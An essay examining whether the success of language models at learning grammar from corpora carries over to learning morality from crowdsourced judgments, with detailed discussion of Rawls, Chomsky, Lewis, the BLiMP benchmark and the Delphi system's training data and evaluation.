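# Why learning grammar from corpora does not license learning morality from human judgments

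## Why compare learning morality with learning grammar?

A language model is a computer program that learns from text how to continue or complete other text. From English text, it learns that "the keys are" is correct and "the keys is" is wrong, although no programmer gives it the rule that a verb agrees with its subject. Researchers have since applied the same method to right and wrong by collecting many people's judgments about everyday acts and training a model to reproduce them. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such system, Delphi, which learned that "helping a friend" is good and that "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad.

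Learning grammar from corpora and learning morality from human judgments look alike. In both cases, nobody writes down the rules, and the model extends a pattern from the examples in its training data to new ones. Since this method plainly works for grammar, one might expect it to work for morality too. That expectation existed in philosophy and psychology before such models did, and it rests on an argument whose steps are worth considering separately.

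### How a model learns from text and from labels

Developers begin with a corpus, a large body of recorded language, which they split into words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every unit that might come next. A training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the unit that did come next. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that unit before the adjustment. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program repeats this step over billions of units.

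The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose writers follow "the keys" only with "are" or "is", and choose "are" 99 times in 100. The model does best by giving "are" a probability of 0.99 and "is" 0.01. "Is" is rare in the corpus, but no label marks it as an error. This training is imitation in an exact sense, because it leads the model to reproduce the distribution of people's outputs.

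Developers can then continue the training on labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the answer they want. For a moral model, the input is a short description of an act, and the label is a verdict that the act is right, wrong or acceptable, given without reasons. The verdicts come from raters, the people whose judgments the developers collect. The arithmetic stays the same, so if nine raters in ten call an act bad, the model does best by giving "bad" a probability of 0.9.

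*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes three such stages in Delphi's development. Delphi started as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that learned by filling gaps in text rather than continuing it. Further training on common-sense questions turned T5 into UNICORN, and training on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments turned UNICORN into Delphi. The middle stage is there because moral judgments often depend on knowledge of how the world works. For example, judging whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what live sockets do. When the moral training began, the model already had English grammar and a good deal of common knowledge, so training on the raters' verdicts only had to add the moral part.

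Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for teaching machines morality from examples rather than principles. The first is that principles conflict in practice, as when someone must lie to spare a loved one's feelings, and machines are bad at applying abstract rules to such cases. The second is that learning from many people's views leaves less room for the researchers' own moral commitments, although some value-laden choices remain. The background to both reasons is the history of artificial intelligence, in which hand-written rules proved brittle and programs that learned from examples succeeded, most strikingly with language.

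### Rawls's procedure and his comparison with grammar

The idea of studying morality through people's judgments is much older than Delphi. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a version in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951). He wanted to know whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests, and he held that the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether there is one. His procedure begins with a class of competent judges, whom he identifies by traits such as knowledge, reasonableness and sympathy, and never by their moral conclusions. He keeps only their considered judgments, which they make carefully, with nothing to gain, and on which they agree over time. The philosopher then looks for an "explication" of these judgments, which is a set of principles, statable in ordinary language, that would lead any competent person who applied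 them intelligently and consistently to the same judgment in each case.

In this early paper, considered judgments are verdicts about which interest should prevail given the facts, stated without reasons. The principles must supply the reasons, and fitting the verdicts is only the first of four grounds for accepting a principle. The second is that competent judges come to accept it after open criticism and discussion. The third is that it settles cases people currently find difficult, as a good scientific theory explains facts that earlier theories could not. The fourth is that when the principle conflicts with some of the judges' own considered judgments, they decide that they were mistaken and the principle was not. In Rawls's example, people often condemn others for traits that those others could not have changed even if they had chosen to. When shown that this conflicts with the principle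 that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such traits, many keep the principle and withdraw the judgment.

Jiang and colleagues write that Rawls's procedure "foreshadowed" the computational framework of Delphi. Both begin from judgments on cases and look for the pattern in them. But Rawls limited his data to the considered judgments of competent judges rather than polling a wide variety of people. His procedure also produces an explication, which is a list of principles that a person can read, dispute and compare with a particular judgment. A trained network stores its pattern in billions of parameters and outputs another verdict, so the judges get no principle to weigh against their own opinions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap when they say that their model supplies only the bottom-up half of Rawls's later method.

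In 1951 Rawls compared ethics with inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion. He made the comparison with grammar later, in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971; revised edition 1999). There he observes that people acquire a skill in judging things just or unjust, and that the number and variety of judgments they are ready to make is potentially infinite. He therefore suggests thinking of moral theory, at first, as an attempt to describe this capacity. A list of judgments would not be enough, because the theorist needs principles from which the judgments would follow, together with the reasons people give for them.

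Rawls then compares the sense of justice to "the sense of grammaticalness", citing the linguist Noam Chomsky in a footnote. Native speakers can tell well-formed sentences of their language from ill-formed ones. Linguists try to formulate explicit principles that draw the same line, and these turn out to go far beyond any rules the speakers could recite. Rawls presumes that, similarly, familiar precepts such as "keep your promises" will not capture the sense of justice, and that an accurate account of it may eventually require fairly sophisticated mathematics. This part of the comparison best suits a machine that learns from examples, because if the principles behind people's judgments are too intricate to state, a system that can learn them without stating them is appealing.

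Rawls hedged the comparison from the start, however, and stressed that the descriptive view of moral theory is provisional. He says that even considered judgments may contain distortions, and that a person who meets an attractive account of justice may revise their judgments to fit it. The aim of moral philosophy is to find the account that matches a person's judgments in "reflective equilibrium", the state reached by revising principles and particular judgments against each other until they fit. A person's sense of justice may change radically in the process.

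The legal scholar John Mikhail, who has defended the comparison at length, separates two problems that Rawls was trying to solve together. In *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (2011), Mikhail explains that a theory has descriptive adequacy if it fits the judgments people make, and normative adequacy if it is right about what one ought to do. Critics such as R. M. Hare and Peter Singer thought Rawls had substituted the first for the second. Mikhail replies that the same principles can satisfy both, and that Rawls hoped to show this. Rawls argues that people would choose his principles in an "original position", an imagined fair situation in which they do not know their own place in society. Mikhail grants that the demand that principles be rational to choose has no clear counterpart in linguistics. The analogy with grammar therefore covers the description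 of the moral sense, but Rawls relies on a separate argument to justify his principles.

### Competence, performance and the idea of a moral grammar

Linguists distinguish competence, the knowledge underlying a skill, from performance, the use of that skill, including mistakes. Hauser, Young and Cushman explain the distinction in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*. Every speaker of English knows that "Romeo loves Juliet" is well formed and that "Him loves her" is not, though few can say why. This knowledge is competence, and it resembles that of a baseball player who runs to the right spot for a catch but can't write down the ball's trajectory. Performance is what the speaker actually says, and it varies with whether the speaker is tired, happy, quarrelling with a lover or addressing a stadium.

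Distinguishing competence from performance gives grammar a notion of error. A tired speaker who says "the keys is" has broken a rule he knows, and he will usually correct himself if a friend repeats the phrase back to him. Considered judgments play a similar role in Rawls's theory. Rawls sets aside judgments that people make when they are frightened, upset or likely to gain from the outcome, because these are poor evidence of their underlying moral capacity. A corpus or a file of raters' verdicts records performance. Anyone who trains a model on such records to learn grammar or morality is hoping that it will recover the competence behind them.

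Mikhail, Hauser and others turned Rawls's remark into a research programme in psychology. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) proposes that the human mind contains a complex set of rules for classifying acts. He argues that this "moral grammar" is partly innate, because children's moral judgments go beyond what experience could have taught them. Researchers in the programme present people with carefully chosen cases and work out the unstated rules that would explain those people's intuitions, much as linguists do with sentences.

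### The inference and its two conclusions

The expectation described at the beginning can now take the form of an argument:

1. Imitation of a community's usage yields the community's grammar.
2. Moral judgment is a capacity similar to grammar, learned or partly innate.
3. So imitation of a community's moral judgments yields morality.

The argument makes explicit what someone must believe to treat success with language as a reason to expect success with morality. Delphi's developers do not put it in these words, and they would qualify its conclusion.

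Psychologists and philosophers dispute the second premise, at least in its stronger forms. Mikhail claims only "modest support" for an innate moral faculty. Mallon, replying to Hauser and colleagues in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, accepts the analogy as a guide to research but finds no evidence of a mental faculty specialised for morality. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, argues that morality is not innate, or at least that the evidence for innateness so far is unpersuasive. The wording "learned or partly innate" is compatible with all these views, and the argument depends little on which is right. If people learn their morality from those around them, a machine might do so as well. If they need innate principles because a child's experience is too thin, a machine might make up the difference with more data than any child receives, such as 1.7 million verdicts.

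The meaning of "yields morality" matters much more. On a modest reading, the trained model predicts people's moral judgments. This can be tested by held-out agreement, which is how often the model matches human labels on cases kept out of training. On an ambitious reading, the model distinguishes right from wrong. If a community is mistaken, a model can meet the modest standard without meeting the ambitious one. Imagine a model trained on the verdicts of gentlemen who thought it shameful to refuse a duel. Even if it predicted every one of those verdicts, it would still give terrible advice to a man who had just been challenged.

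Descriptions of Delphi move between predicting people's moral judgments and learning what is right. In 2021 Jiang and colleagues called their framework descriptive, but they also wrote of "teaching machines moral sense" and reported that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time on unseen examples. In their 2025 article they describe the same figure more carefully, as agreement with crowdworkers' labels, and add that they do not necessarily endorse those labels. But they still call the collection of judgments a textbook and write of the need to teach AI systems with "moral textbooks". People consult a textbook to learn what is true of its subject, which they can't learn from a record of opinions alone.

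The habit extends well beyond one system. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that these evaluations focus on whether models match human judgments in curated scenarios. Such tests bear directly on the modest conclusion, but they support the ambitious one only if matching people's judgments is the same as being right, or at least a reliable sign of it.

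Models can learn to predict moral judgments, often very well, and a sceptic about machine morality has no reason to deny this. Only the ambitious conclusion is in dispute, and the difficulty lies in the word "similar" in the second premise. Grammar and moral judgment may be similar in being intricate, open-ended and hard to put into words, but these similarities concern how people acquire and exercise the two skills. The first premise also depends on how the data used for learning relate to the target, which is whatever makes an output correct. The conclusion follows only if a community's verdicts relate to right and wrong in the same way that its usage relates to grammar.

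## Why does imitating usage succeed for grammar?

A model that learns grammar from a corpus learns from a record of how people use their language, and that same use determines which of their sentences are correct. Succeeding at imitation therefore counts as succeeding at grammar. In few other subjects are the data so close to the target. Researchers must still show that a model does succeed, and linguists have argued at length about how to measure this.

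### Measuring grammar with minimal pairs

Fluent output is weak evidence that a model has learned a rule, because the model may be repeating phrases from its corpus. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one grammatical feature and only one is acceptable. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" differ only in whether the verb agrees with its plural subject. The model gets this pair right if it gives the first sentence a higher probability.

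To find the probability of a sentence, one multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each word in turn:

P(The cats annoy Tim) = P(The) × P(cats | The) × P(annoy | The cats) × P(Tim | The cats annoy)

The bar means "given the words so far". Both sentences begin with "The cats", so their first two factors are identical, and any difference in probability comes from the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The cats" the model gives "annoy" a probability of 0.0004 and "annoys" 0.00001, and that it gives "Tim" 0.002 after either verb. The correct sentence is then 40 times as probable as the incorrect one. Both probabilities are tiny, as they are for almost any particular sentence, but the test depends only on which is higher. Repeating it with many different nouns and verbs shows whether the model follows agreement in general.

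*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known collection of such pairs, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Linguists wrote templates for 67 contrasts in English, and a program filled each template with words to make 1,000 pairs. A simple model based on counts of five-word sequences got 61.2% of the pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, got 81.5%, while individual English speakers agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 nearly matched people, with 89.0% against 90.9%. It did much worse than people on "islands", which are phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of. For example, English speakers accept "Which bikes is John fixing?" but reject "Which is John fixing bikes?" GPT-2 scored 70.6% on island contrasts, against 84.9% for people.

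Templates written by linguists determined which sentence in each pair counted as acceptable, and Warstadt and colleagues checked these labels with native speakers. They showed five pairs from each contrast to twenty speakers, and kept the contrast only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of the five. They dropped the two contrasts that failed.

In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues (2023) object that the templates produce repetitive sentences with implausible meanings. BLiMP does contain odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argued that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so any difference in their probabilities must come from the grammar.

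### What the probability of a sentence can show

A sentence can be grammatical and still very improbable, so probability may seem the wrong thing to measure. Chomsky made this point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Nobody had any reason to write this sentence before he did, yet speakers accept it as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse order.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why comparing pairs gets round the problem. They treat every sentence in a corpus as the product of a message, which the writer wants to convey, and of the writer's success or failure in expressing it by the rules. Let P(*m*) be the probability of the message and ε the small probability of an error. The grammatical sentence *s* is then about as probable as its message. Its ungrammatical partner *s′* turns up mainly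 when someone means *m* and makes a mistake:

log P(*s*) ≈ log P(*m*)

log P(*s′*) ≈ log P(*m*) + log ε + log *A*

*A* corrects for the number of different mistakes a writer could make and for nearby messages that might produce the same faulty string. Hu and colleagues treat it as constant. Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(*m*), so the difference depends only on how rare errors are. If writers err once in a hundred sentences and *A* equals 1, the grammatical sentence is a hundred times as probable as its ungrammatical partner, whatever their topic.

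When two sentences carry different messages, the rarity of one message can easily outweigh that factor of a hundred. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical, presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of the English pairs. The researchers then mixed all the sentences together and measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one. The result never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, even after they corrected the scores for length and word frequency. So no probability cut-off will separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but a well-matched pair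 can still show whether a model has learned a particular rule.

### The dispute over acceptability judgments

Another way to test a model is to ask it whether sentences are grammatically correct. In 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada did this with three language models and 80 English sentences. They concluded that the models were biased towards answering "yes" and failed to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

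Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests more than grammar, since a model must also know what "grammatically correct" means. They instead wrote a matched partner for each of the 80 sentences and compared the probabilities the models gave to each pair. The models scored at or near the maximum on every construction except centre embedding, which places clauses inside one another, as in "The cat the dog the man owned chased ran away". People also struggled with those sentences, scoring below chance. The probabilities also tracked individual human answers: the less surprising a model found a sentence relative to its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the exact question and answer options given to the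 human participants, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the official labels more often than people did, while two older models remained near chance. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, judged that the original negative results needed strong qualification.

Leivada and colleagues answered that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already differs from them. The 2025 analysis by Hu and Wilcox's group partly answers this objection by predicting that, even in a model that has learned the rules, probabilities will fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences are unpaired. The analysis does not show that models can judge single sentences as people do.

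Tang and Qu's *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) narrows the disagreement. They asked three recent models to choose the better sentence in 348 BLiMP pairs, each of which about twenty speakers had judged. The models agreed with the majority of speakers on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five speakers did. When the models rated each sentence on its own, agreement fell to 81–90%, so Leivada's point about comparisons still partly holds.

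On 19 pairs in the same experiment, no more than half of the speakers chose the sentence that BLiMP labels as acceptable. A single speaker caught 47% of such cases, while the models choosing between sentences caught 9–20%. The models' high agreement thus came partly from matching the benchmark's labels even where speakers did not. Nineteen pairs is a small sample, and Tang and Qu caution that the speakers' answers may reflect dialect or the way the task was set. But where speakers really do reject a label, a model that repeats it has the grammar wrong.

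Direct questions remain unreliable for smaller models and those not trained to follow instructions. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) asked 19 models to choose between two sentences labelled A and B, then swapped the order. Ten of the models gave the same letter both times on more than 95% of the pairs, so their answers reflected position far more than grammar. When scored by the probabilities they assigned to the sentences, the same 19 models averaged 95.1% on Ukrainian subject-verb agreement.

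People also judge acceptability in degrees, and models follow these judgments fairly well. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that early transformer models predicted people's average ratings of sentences with correlations of 0.70–0.74, up from 0.53 for an older kind of network. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) reports correlations between 0.54 and 0.80 for questions such as "What did she go to the shop and buy?", on which speakers' opinions vary a good deal. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) argues that even larger models do not comprehend language as humans do. That may be true, but a model can make verbs agree with their subjects without understanding what the sentence is about.

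### Why matching speakers counts as being correct

Both sides of this dispute appeal to what speakers accept. The sentences that Dentella and colleagues labelled ungrammatical include some that use "themselves" for one person, and one group of participants accepted all of these. Dentella and colleagues attributed such answers to lapses in performance. Hu and Mahowald's group thought it more likely that these participants spoke a variety of English in which the sentences are grammatical. If so, the label is wrong for those speakers, and it would be odd to ask them to change their English to fit it.

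The philosopher David Lewis explained where speakers get this authority in "Languages and Language" (1975). In the abstract, a language is a function that pairs sentences with meanings, and there are endlessly many such functions. Lewis argued that one of them is the language of a particular population because of a convention of truthfulness and trust, under which people try to say only sentences that are true in that language and believe the sentences they hear from others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a convention requires that everyone conforms, that everyone believes the others do, and that this belief gives each person a reason to keep conforming. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) add that a different regularity must have been possible, and that all these conditions must be common knowledge in the population.

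Driving on the right is a convention in the same sense. French drivers keep right because they expect other drivers to, and the left would have worked just as well. It makes no sense to ask whether all of France is wrong about which side is correct.

Lewis's main concern was meaning, but the account extends to grammar, because a string of words is a sentence of a population's language only if the function that population uses assigns it a meaning. There is no further fact about English verbs, beyond the settled usage and competence of English speakers, that all of those speakers might have missed. If everyone began to say "the keys is" and kept saying it without feeling they had made a mistake, the language would have changed, and the old rule would describe an earlier stage of it.

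The same holds for dialects. In parts of Scotland and western Pennsylvania, people say "the car needs washed", where most English speakers would say "needs washing" or "needs to be washed". Since the whole community uses the construction, it is correct there. A model that marks it as an error has learned another community's English. BLiMP covers only mainstream American English, so its scores measure command of that variety. Correctness also depends on the period. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913 does better on a common-sense test when the test is rewritten in period prose, while modern models do worse.

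If the goal is to match usage, then training on more examples from the right speakers should correct many of a model's mistakes. Researchers broadly find that it does. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, trained small models on Romanian captions from videos for children, and accuracy on minimal pairs rose by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in text. In the Ukrainian study, models trained on many languages gave the correct vocative, the form a name takes when addressing someone, the higher probability in only about 8% of pairs. Further training on Ukrainian text raised one model from 27% to 56% and another from 25% to 51%. Those scores are still close to chance, but both models improved without anyone explaining the vocative to them.

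### Slips and typing errors in the corpus

Corpora also contain slips of the tongue and typing errors, and a model trained by imitation learns to predict those too. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The verb should agree with "key", but the plural "cabinets" is closer to it, and people often make this mistake. The faulty sentence is almost certainly more common than many correct sentences with complicated meanings.

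Usage can serve as the standard of correctness even though it includes mistakes, because settled usage also shows the competence behind people's slips. Someone who writes "the key to the cabinets are" will write "the key is" almost everywhere else. *Linguistic Normativity, Idiolectic vs. Social* (2013) describes such slips as errors relative to the speaker's own idiolect, or personal version of the language. A speaker may also depart from the norms of the wider community. In both cases the standard comes from what speakers do and know, either this speaker on other occasions or the people around them.

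A model trained only to predict text might still confuse what is common with what is correct. Wang and colleagues looked for this distinction inside six models. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. When tested on sentences that people had labelled, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones better than the model's own probabilities did. It was worse at separating plausible statements from implausible ones, which suggests that it had picked up grammar in particular. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that similar probes detect a mixture of grammaticality and general acceptability, in which grammaticality dominates. These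 results show that a model trained to predict a corpus full of errors can still represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, though they don't prove that the model uses this information when it writes.

A mistake in usage can also become correct if enough speakers adopt it. English speakers once said "a napron". Over time people mistook the phrase for "an apron", the new division spread, and "apron" is now the only correct form.

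### Chomsky's mental grammar

Chomsky would object to much of this, because he denies that linguistics is about a shared practice or a body of utterances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky* explains that, for him, a language is a state of a particular mental system, whose exact settings depend on the language a child hears. He calls this state an I-language, for "internal" and "individual", and contrasts it with E-language, the external language of utterances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Idiolects* record his complaint that a language in Lewis's sense is a set of utterances "selected on some obscure basis".

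On this view, a corpus is only incomplete evidence about grammar, because two different grammars can generate exactly the same sentences. Lewis accepted this and saw no promising way to say which of two such grammars a population uses. *‘I’ before ‘E’* (2012), a post on a linguistics blog, singles out a passage in which he even allowed that people might use a language without having any grammar represented in their heads. For Chomsky, the grammar in the head is what needs to be explained. A model could match speakers on every minimal pair and still work quite differently from them, so high scores on BLiMP do not show that the model has an English speaker's mental grammar, or that children learn as models do.

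On Chomsky's view, correctness still depends on speakers, but the standard lies in their individual minds rather than their common practice. A sentence is grammatical for a speaker because that speaker's own mental grammar generates it. If everyone in a village has acquired the same grammar, nothing outside their heads could make that grammar incorrect. An engineer who wants a machine to write acceptable English, and isn't defending a theory of the mind, can also be content with matching what speakers produce and accept.

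Barber's *Idiolectal Error* raises a puzzle about how a speaker could ever be wrong about their own language. If my language is simply what I know, my beliefs about it seem to be automatically correct, yet a genuine belief cannot be correct merely because someone holds it. Part of the answer is that people misdescribe their own speech. A man may sincerely deny that he ever ends a sentence with a preposition, and then ask, "Which train is my wife coming on?" His own speech shows that his belief about his grammar is false.

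### When rule books and usage disagree

A rule of grammar is a claim about how people speak and write, so it is wrong if competent speakers regularly do otherwise, even if grammarians endorse it. For generations, schoolbooks told children not to split an infinitive, as in "to boldly go", but linguists treat this rule as false. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum lists it among the "ghost rules" that never correctly described English, together with the rule against using "they" for one person. Barber and Stainton (2021), in *Linguistic prescriptivism*, note that linguistics students learn the faults of such grammars in their first semester, and as philosophers they side with the linguists on split infinitives. *The Economist*, which had long banned split infinitives, changed its style guide to allow them, according to an article in Language Log's *Archive for Prescriptivist poppycock*. Other constructions,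 such as "the keys is", are still mistakes in standard English. A model that learns from a corpus to split infinitives therefore follows English grammar more accurately than the schoolbooks described it.

Ukrainian is a harder case. Usage handbooks condemn certain calques, which are phrases copied piece by piece, in this case from Russian. The handbooks prescribe *porushyty pytannia* for "to raise a question", but journalists ordinarily write *pidniaty pytannia*. Babarytskyi and colleagues found that models trained on many languages gave the handbook's phrase the higher probability only 16% of the time, and models with extra training in Ukrainian only 25%. They count this as failure because their benchmark measures agreement with a codified standard rather than what speakers find acceptable. Such a test is useful to an office that must publish in standard Ukrainian.

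The models had accurately learned how Ukrainian writers use the language, but the handbooks prescribe something different. People made the handbooks' standard too. Babarytskyi and colleagues dropped one contrast, between two words for "probably", after both native speakers who checked it rejected the official answer. It is still disputed whether standard Ukrainian should follow the practice of most writers or that of the people who codify the language. If writers come to follow the handbooks, the prescribed phrases will become ordinary, and models trained on later text will learn them by imitation.

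## What does a model trained on crowd moral judgments learn?

Delphi learned to predict the moral judgments of a fairly small, fairly uniform group of people, and it predicts them well in most everyday cases. Its developers published enough detail to show who those people were, what they judged and how the model was scored.

### The judgments in the Norm Bank

The developers merged five existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million examples. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied the judgments in all five. The counts below come from the preprint by Jiang and colleagues, and the count for Social Chemistry combines its two question formats.

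| Dataset | What the workers wrote or judged | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Stories in which someone follows or breaks a Social Chemistry rule | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of acts, compared with each other | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts, marked for offensiveness | 28,242 |
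| ETHICS | Scenarios of one or two sentences | 20,948 |

A rule of thumb in Social Chemistry pairs a judgment with an action, such as "it's rude" with "running the blender at 5am". Many of the situations come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that this forum supplies all or much of the material in three of the Norm Bank's five datasets. The Norm Bank therefore has many cases about weddings, flatmates and difficult relatives, but few in which someone does great harm for the sake of some benefit, a gap that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

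Delphi's 1.7 million training examples come from far fewer separate judgments. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules, and the developers' software turned each into about five examples. It added the original situation, rephrased statements as questions and varied the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza"). It also reversed some rules, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" produced a second statement calling this rude, which Delphi had to reject. Some labels came from writing tasks rather than verdicts. For Moral Stories, workers received a rule and wrote one action that followed it and one that broke it, and the developers labelled the first good and the second bad.

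The raters were few as well. Social Chemistry had 137 workers, of whom 89% were white, 55% were women and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. Their rules account for about 87% of the Norm Bank, the data Delphi learned from. The workers behind Moral Stories and the Social Bias Inference Corpus were also mostly white, at 77% and 82%. The original papers on ETHICS and Scruples report no such figures.

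ETHICS and Scruples belong to the same line of research as Delphi. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) groups ETHICS with Delphi among early efforts that treated machine morality as a problem of predicting human judgments. Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS to test models on justice, duty, virtue, happiness and common-sense morality, and deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing. For Scruples, Lourie and colleagues collected a community's judgments on 32,000 real anecdotes.

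### How Delphi gives its answers

Delphi has two main question formats. In the free-form format, a user describes an act, and the model assigns it to one of three classes: good, bad or "discretionary", meaning the choice is up to the individual. It adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, the user enters a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", and the model outputs agreement or disagreement, also with a phrase ("no, women can"). The developers used the pairs from Scruples to train Delphi on a third format, which compares two acts, but they did not intend people to use it.

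Training UNICORN on the Norm Bank to produce Delphi took about three days. UNICORN's earlier training in common sense made little difference. Plain T5 trained on the Norm Bank separated bad acts from all others with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for Delphi.

### What the score of 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues calculated Delphi's score of 92.8% by showing Mechanical Turk workers a sample of its answers and asking whether each was plausible. Three workers assessed each answer, and the majority decided. They accepted 91.2% of the free-form answers and 94.3% of the yes/no answers, and the score is the average of the two. Workers from the same marketplace had also supplied the training labels. The procedure doesn't test whether Delphi's answers are morally correct.

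The developers also measured held-out agreement in the strict sense, by comparing Delphi's answers directly with the original labels. Agreement was 80.4% with all three classes and 93.5% when they merged "good" with "discretionary". They describe the boundary between those two classes as unclear because acts like eating apples could fall on either side. A program that put every act in the merged class would score 66.1%.

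In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 79.5%, and they conclude that general training gives language models only a limited moral sense. But GPT-4 was given no examples from the Norm Bank, while Delphi had trained on more than a million. The older GPT-3 scored 75.2% with three examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty. The twenty-seven additional short examples are unlikely to have improved its morals, and more probably showed it what sort of answer these raters expect. The often-quoted 60.2% for GPT-3 with no examples is not strictly comparable with Delphi's 92.8%, because the developers scored it automatically instead of asking workers to assess it.

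Delphi's training produced a similar result. With only 0.1% of the training data, about 1,400 examples, the model reached 86.9%, and with all of it 93.2%. (In the preprint, this test used a smaller version of T5.) A thousand times more data added about six percentage points. Ordinary text is full of praise and blame, and a model trained on a lot of it seems to need only a little further training to turn what it has learned into verdicts.

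The kind of example mattered more than the number in training Delphi. A mixture of simple acts ("speaking") and acts in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, while seven times as many simple acts gave 87.1%. The developers also wrote 259 test cases by adding details to plain situations. For instance, Delphi's output was negative for mowing the lawn late at night, but not when the case added that you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got 88.7% of these cases right, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3's best result, so it was doing more than reacting to single words.

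Delphi could still fail in ways no rater would. It classed practising the drums as acceptable at noon and at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It classed genocide as wrong, but as "okay" when the genocide created jobs. After the developers put Delphi online in October 2021, members of the public competed to find such answers. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council in 2022, recall that an early version classed violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as wrong, and that a later one classed spending $15 million on the children's Christmas presents as okay but $15 billion as wasteful.

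These are failures by the raters' own standard. The raters would reject the verdict on genocide at once, and more of their judgments could help correct it, much as more Ukrainian text improved the models that had got the vocative wrong.

### The human-rights probe

One of the developers' tests used a standard that did not come from the crowd. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, from "women" to "people from North Korea", to produce 8,094 prompts such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone should have every right, and counted each model answer that departed from this as evidence of bias.

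Delphi failed on 1.3% of the prompts, or about 105. The failure rate was highest for socioeconomic groups, at 6.1%, with poor and homeless people among the worst affected. Socioeconomic groups make up 13 of the 213 identities but account for about 30 of the failures. People from particular countries, including North Korea and Iran, account for roughly another 46. Delphi had no failures for gender or sexual orientation.

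The developers then changed "have the right" to "should have the right", and failures fell to 0.2%, or about 15 prompts. They take this as a sign that the model "has learned human aspiration against social biases". A simpler explanation is that "should" removes an ambiguity, and many of the original failures may have been answers to a factual question. "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country" can be a moral claim, but it can also be a factual claim about North Korea, which is false in practice. Seven of the 38 statements describe abuses, such as "are punished for something they haven't done", and the model was supposed to reject them. Someone who agrees that this happens to homeless people may be reporting what they know about the courts rather than approving of it.

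A study can avoid the problem by asking the two questions separately. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) does this for dilemmas about reporting someone's wrongdoing. Its prompts ask a model whether reporting is right and whether people do report, and also whether the model itself would.

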